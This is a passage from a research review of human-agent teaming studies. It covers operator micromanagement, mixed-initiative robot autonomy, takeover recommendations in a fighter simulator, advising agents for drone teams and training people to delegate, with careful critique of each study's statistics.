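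This seems to be the thirty-person experiment in Clare's thesis. Some participants had a fixed formula, some could prioritize one goal at a time, and some could select any combination of goals. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, and the orders changed every five minutes in one of them.

Letting people change the goals made no significant difference to overall mission performance, measured by the area searched, the targets found and tracked, and the number of hostile targets destroyed. With only about ten people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But people who could tick several goals seemed to know more about what was happening. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than people restricted to one goal (p = 0.013), and relabelled unknown targets more accurately than people with the fixed formula (p = 0.003).

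People who could select only one goal changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, or once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for those who could select several. If ordered to track targets closely and save fuel, someone who can select several goals can choose both, while someone limited to one has to keep switching. A control that is too coarse for the job can therefore encourage frequent commands.

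Clare and colleagues think that having to make so many changes also explains why some people in this group broke mission rules. But only three people in the whole experiment broke them. With groups of ten, all three would be in the same group by chance about 9% of the time, so the explanation is plausible but not well established.

People who could select several goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their results were no better. Clare and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in an earlier study by Forest and others. Its six participants rated the interface with the most control over the formula highest, but the best plans, judged by time and target value, came from an interface that gave them no such control. The participants may have been considering risks that this measure didn't include.

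Operators in the MIT experiment could never command a single vehicle directly, so the results don't show whether people who could both choose goals and steer vehicles would stop steering. At least one operator would probably have used waypoints if they had been available. This participant, who could tick several goals, complained of having "to trick it into doing things".

### Letting the robot change the control level

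An operator may be too busy to notice that the control level no longer suits the task. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can change the level. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes such a system for a robot that an operator could drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map. The program compares the robot's speed with how fast an ideal planner would move it towards its goal. If the robot falls too far behind, the program switches between manual and autonomous driving.

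Robots often slow down briefly for good reason, so the program uses a running average of the shortfall in speed. If *e*(*t*) is the latest shortfall, the average is

*E*(*t*) = 0.06 *e*(*t*) + 0.94 *E*(*t* − 1)

A robot that stands still has a shortfall of 0.1 metres per second, the largest value the program uses. If the average shortfall starts at zero, it takes 20 updates to pass 0.07, the threshold in an early version. A stop of five updates raises the average to 0.027, which is too low to change the control level.

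The early version still switched too often in a pilot test. The final version replaces the sharp threshold with overlapping ranges for small, medium and large errors. It also never switches while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is probably trying to get out of a difficult spot.

In one experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors. In another, operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot waited or drove itself. In a later experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search offices for stuffed animals that represented disaster victims.

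| Robot | Who could change the level | Time (seconds) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Changes by operator | Changes by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator only | 419 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Simulated | Program only | 392 | 28.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Simulated | Either | 374 | 33.2 | 12.3 | 1.3 |
| Real | Nobody (manual driving) | 366 | 38.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Real | Operator only | 328 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
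| Real | Either | 350 | 29.9 | 11.7 | 3.4 |

With the simulated robot, people were faster and reported less workload when they shared the choice with the program than when they chose alone. They also compared the pictures about as quickly as when they had no robot to drive. However, the same people had produced the operator-only results seven months earlier, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

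The comparison between letting the program choose the level alone and letting people change it too is fairer, because Chiou and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions. People finished 18 seconds sooner when they shared the choice, but their workload was slightly higher. This favours leaving operators in control, although these people had already practised choosing the level in the earlier study.

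Sharing the choice didn't make operators less active. People who often changed the level when they chose alone also changed it often when they shared the choice (a correlation of 0.85), and for four of the 16 the program never stepped in. The program's main benefit may have been reassurance. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". Someone who believes this can give their full attention to other work, which the seven micromanagers failed to do.

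Results with the real robot were much less encouraging. Sharing the choice made no significant difference to time or workload compared with letting the operator choose alone, and control switched significantly more often. The program measured progress only against the planned path, so if an operator drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the program counted this as poor progress and took over, and the operator then took control back. Operators changed the level themselves more often than when they chose alone, so sharing the choice can produce extra commands.

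Runs also took longer when the program stepped in more (a correlation of 0.68). The struggle for control may have wasted time, or slower operators may have needed more help.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that the program should consider what the operator is trying to do and explain why it is changing the level. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted a path planner's new route for a drone twice as often when they could see why it proposed the change, though accepting it helps only if the route is better.

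### Recommending a takeover

Requiring the operator's approval before software takes control can avoid some of this conflict. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for comparing ways of sharing control. It has three modes. In manual mode, the pilot makes every decision. In dynamic mode, the software recommends a takeover, which the pilot can accept or refuse. In automatic mode, the software can take control when certain conditions hold.

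In a pilot study, participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter. They had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden zones. The study compared flying without help, flying with a simple autopilot that participants could switch on, and receiving recommendations to let the software control altitude and heading. It didn't test the automatic mode.

| Help available | Performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
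|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 | 2.75 |
| Autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| Recommendations | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 | 4.4 |

The paper reports these impressive-looking results without giving the number of participants or any significance tests. The averages would fit eight flights per condition, perhaps four people flying each condition twice. If each mission had three targets, participants would have missed 8, 3 and 2 strikes out of 24, so the autopilot and the recommendations would differ by a single strike.

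The list of sessions also puts the flights without help first and those with recommendations last, then repeats that order. If participants flew in that order, practice on the same mission would have biased the comparison in favour of the recommendations.

Pilots reported being more alert when they received recommendations. This is some evidence against the worry that help makes people passive, but the pilots rated their own alertness, and a recommendation can make someone more alert without improving their judgement. Recommendations also take time to consider, as the replanning prompts did at MIT.

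### Advice on where to look

An operator with several agents may give many useful commands but attend to the wrong agent at the wrong moment. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, developed a program that suggests what the operator should do next. They tested it in a simulation where one person supervised six drones searching a town for missing people.

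The drones scanned their areas by themselves and sent an alert when they detected a possible person. Operators had to check these alerts, deal with breakdowns and adjust settings such as flying height and the confidence level required for an alert. The advising program ranked possible actions and displayed up to three. Operators could ignore these suggestions and could still fly any drone by hand.

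To rank the actions, the program needed an estimate of their long-term effects. Barr and colleagues recorded people doing the task without advice, then made small changes to their actions and simulated the results. This gave them about 1,000 artificial missions to train the program on, so they didn't have to recruit hundreds of operators.

Participants in the main experiment did two missions with advice and two without. With advice, they found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and their drones scanned 26.2% more of the area (p = 0.002). Their workload ratings hardly differed, at 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an improvement. The evidence is stronger for the larger search area than for the extra targets, because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the number of targets.

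The advice increased one kind of intervention. Operators changed the drones' settings or an area's difficulty rating an average of 6.75 times per mission with advice and 2.25 times without it. The program suggested 4.25 of those 6.75 changes, and operators made the other 2.5 on their own initiative, about as many as without advice. Without advice, they had probably been adjusting the settings too little. For a team like this, a designer who aimed only to reduce the number of commands could make the results worse.

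The program couldn't interpret messages about where people might be, so operators had to act on those themselves. Its list also took a few seconds to update. When an early version put its advice in a separate tab, operators often missed important messages because they were busy answering the drones' alerts.

A similar program might help in the aircraft game by warning participants that their own aircraft was approaching a weapon. It would have to account for both aircraft, since a program that only suggested better waypoints for the agent could make participants neglect their own aircraft even more.

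### Practice in handing work over

Training can also change how much people delegate. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024), people in virtual reality built two railway networks at once while new stations kept appearing. They could add stations, lines and trains themselves or ask an agent by voice to do it, and the agent acted only when asked.

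In the first of two small studies, four people practised however they liked and four had guided practice. An experimenter told the guided group to give the agent particular jobs at set times. After that, every 30 seconds, they had to use the agent for their next action. When practice ended, all four people in the guided group chose to use the agent, about once for every 12 actions of their own, compared with one of the four who had practised freely. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven.

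In the second study, five more people had guided practice, and all five used the agent. But the guidance didn't increase the number of passengers delivered in either study. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who practise freely may learn more about designing networks, while guided practice teaches them to work with the agent. Practice time is limited, so a trainer may have to choose between the two.

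Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, also found that guided practice made teamwork much more robust, and this time the teams that had it tended to score higher too. The agent helped most when people used it in the highest-stakes periods of the game, so good training may need to teach people when to delegate, as well as to delegate more often. People can form a habit of delegating by following a rule to use the agent every 30 seconds, but they can't learn from it when delegating is most useful.

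These studies dealt with people who used an agent too little, which is a different problem from micromanagement. Still, a person used to handing over a whole job may be less likely to steer the agent step by step. The aircraft game offers only limited support for this, because people who practised with the agent left it on Auto most at first but commanded it more in later rounds.

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated a broader approach, training people in teamwork skills to help them work better with an agent. The National Academies cite evidence that team training improves performance, but that evidence comes from teams of people. Skills such as asking a colleague for help may not carry over to an agent that can't explain what it is doing.

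### Will operators be ready when the agent fails?

One objection to all these remedies is that people who give fewer commands may be less able to take over when the agent fails, as in the thirty-person control task described earlier. They also get less practice.

Designers can reply that the operator may override the agent at any time, which is true of the advising program for drones and of the robot that either a person or the software could switch. It is less true of the MIT planner, which never accepted commands to a single vehicle. Paul and colleagues also say that a future version of their system may bypass the pilot when a person would have too little time to decide.

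Even an override that is always available helps only if the operator notices the problem in time to use it. If an aircraft will enter a weapon's range in four seconds and its operator needs six to notice and respond, the operator will respond too late. Designers therefore have to show that operators can still use the override in time after leaving the agent alone for a long period.

Chiou and colleagues came closest to testing this, because sensor noise disrupted the robot's autonomous driving partway through each run. But their operators had just passed a driving test and, when they shared control of the simulated robot, changed the autonomy level themselves about every 30 seconds, so they had little chance to get out of practice. The experimenters also reported how long the whole run took, not how quickly operators noticed the noise or took over.

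We learn even less about readiness from the other experiments. The sensors in the MIT simulation never made mistakes. Barr and colleagues included drone breakdowns, but these triggered alerts, and they didn't test whether operators would notice if the advising program failed. MIT operators who could tick several goals had better awareness, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people can follow a mission well without steering, but it doesn't show that they could take the controls quickly.

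Experimenters could test this directly in the aircraft game. They could encourage half the participants to leave the agent alone for several rounds, let the others command it as they liked, and then make the agent fly into weapons' ranges without warning. They would need to record how long each person took to notice and respond, as well as the damage to both aircraft, because a participant may lose their own aircraft while rescuing the agent.
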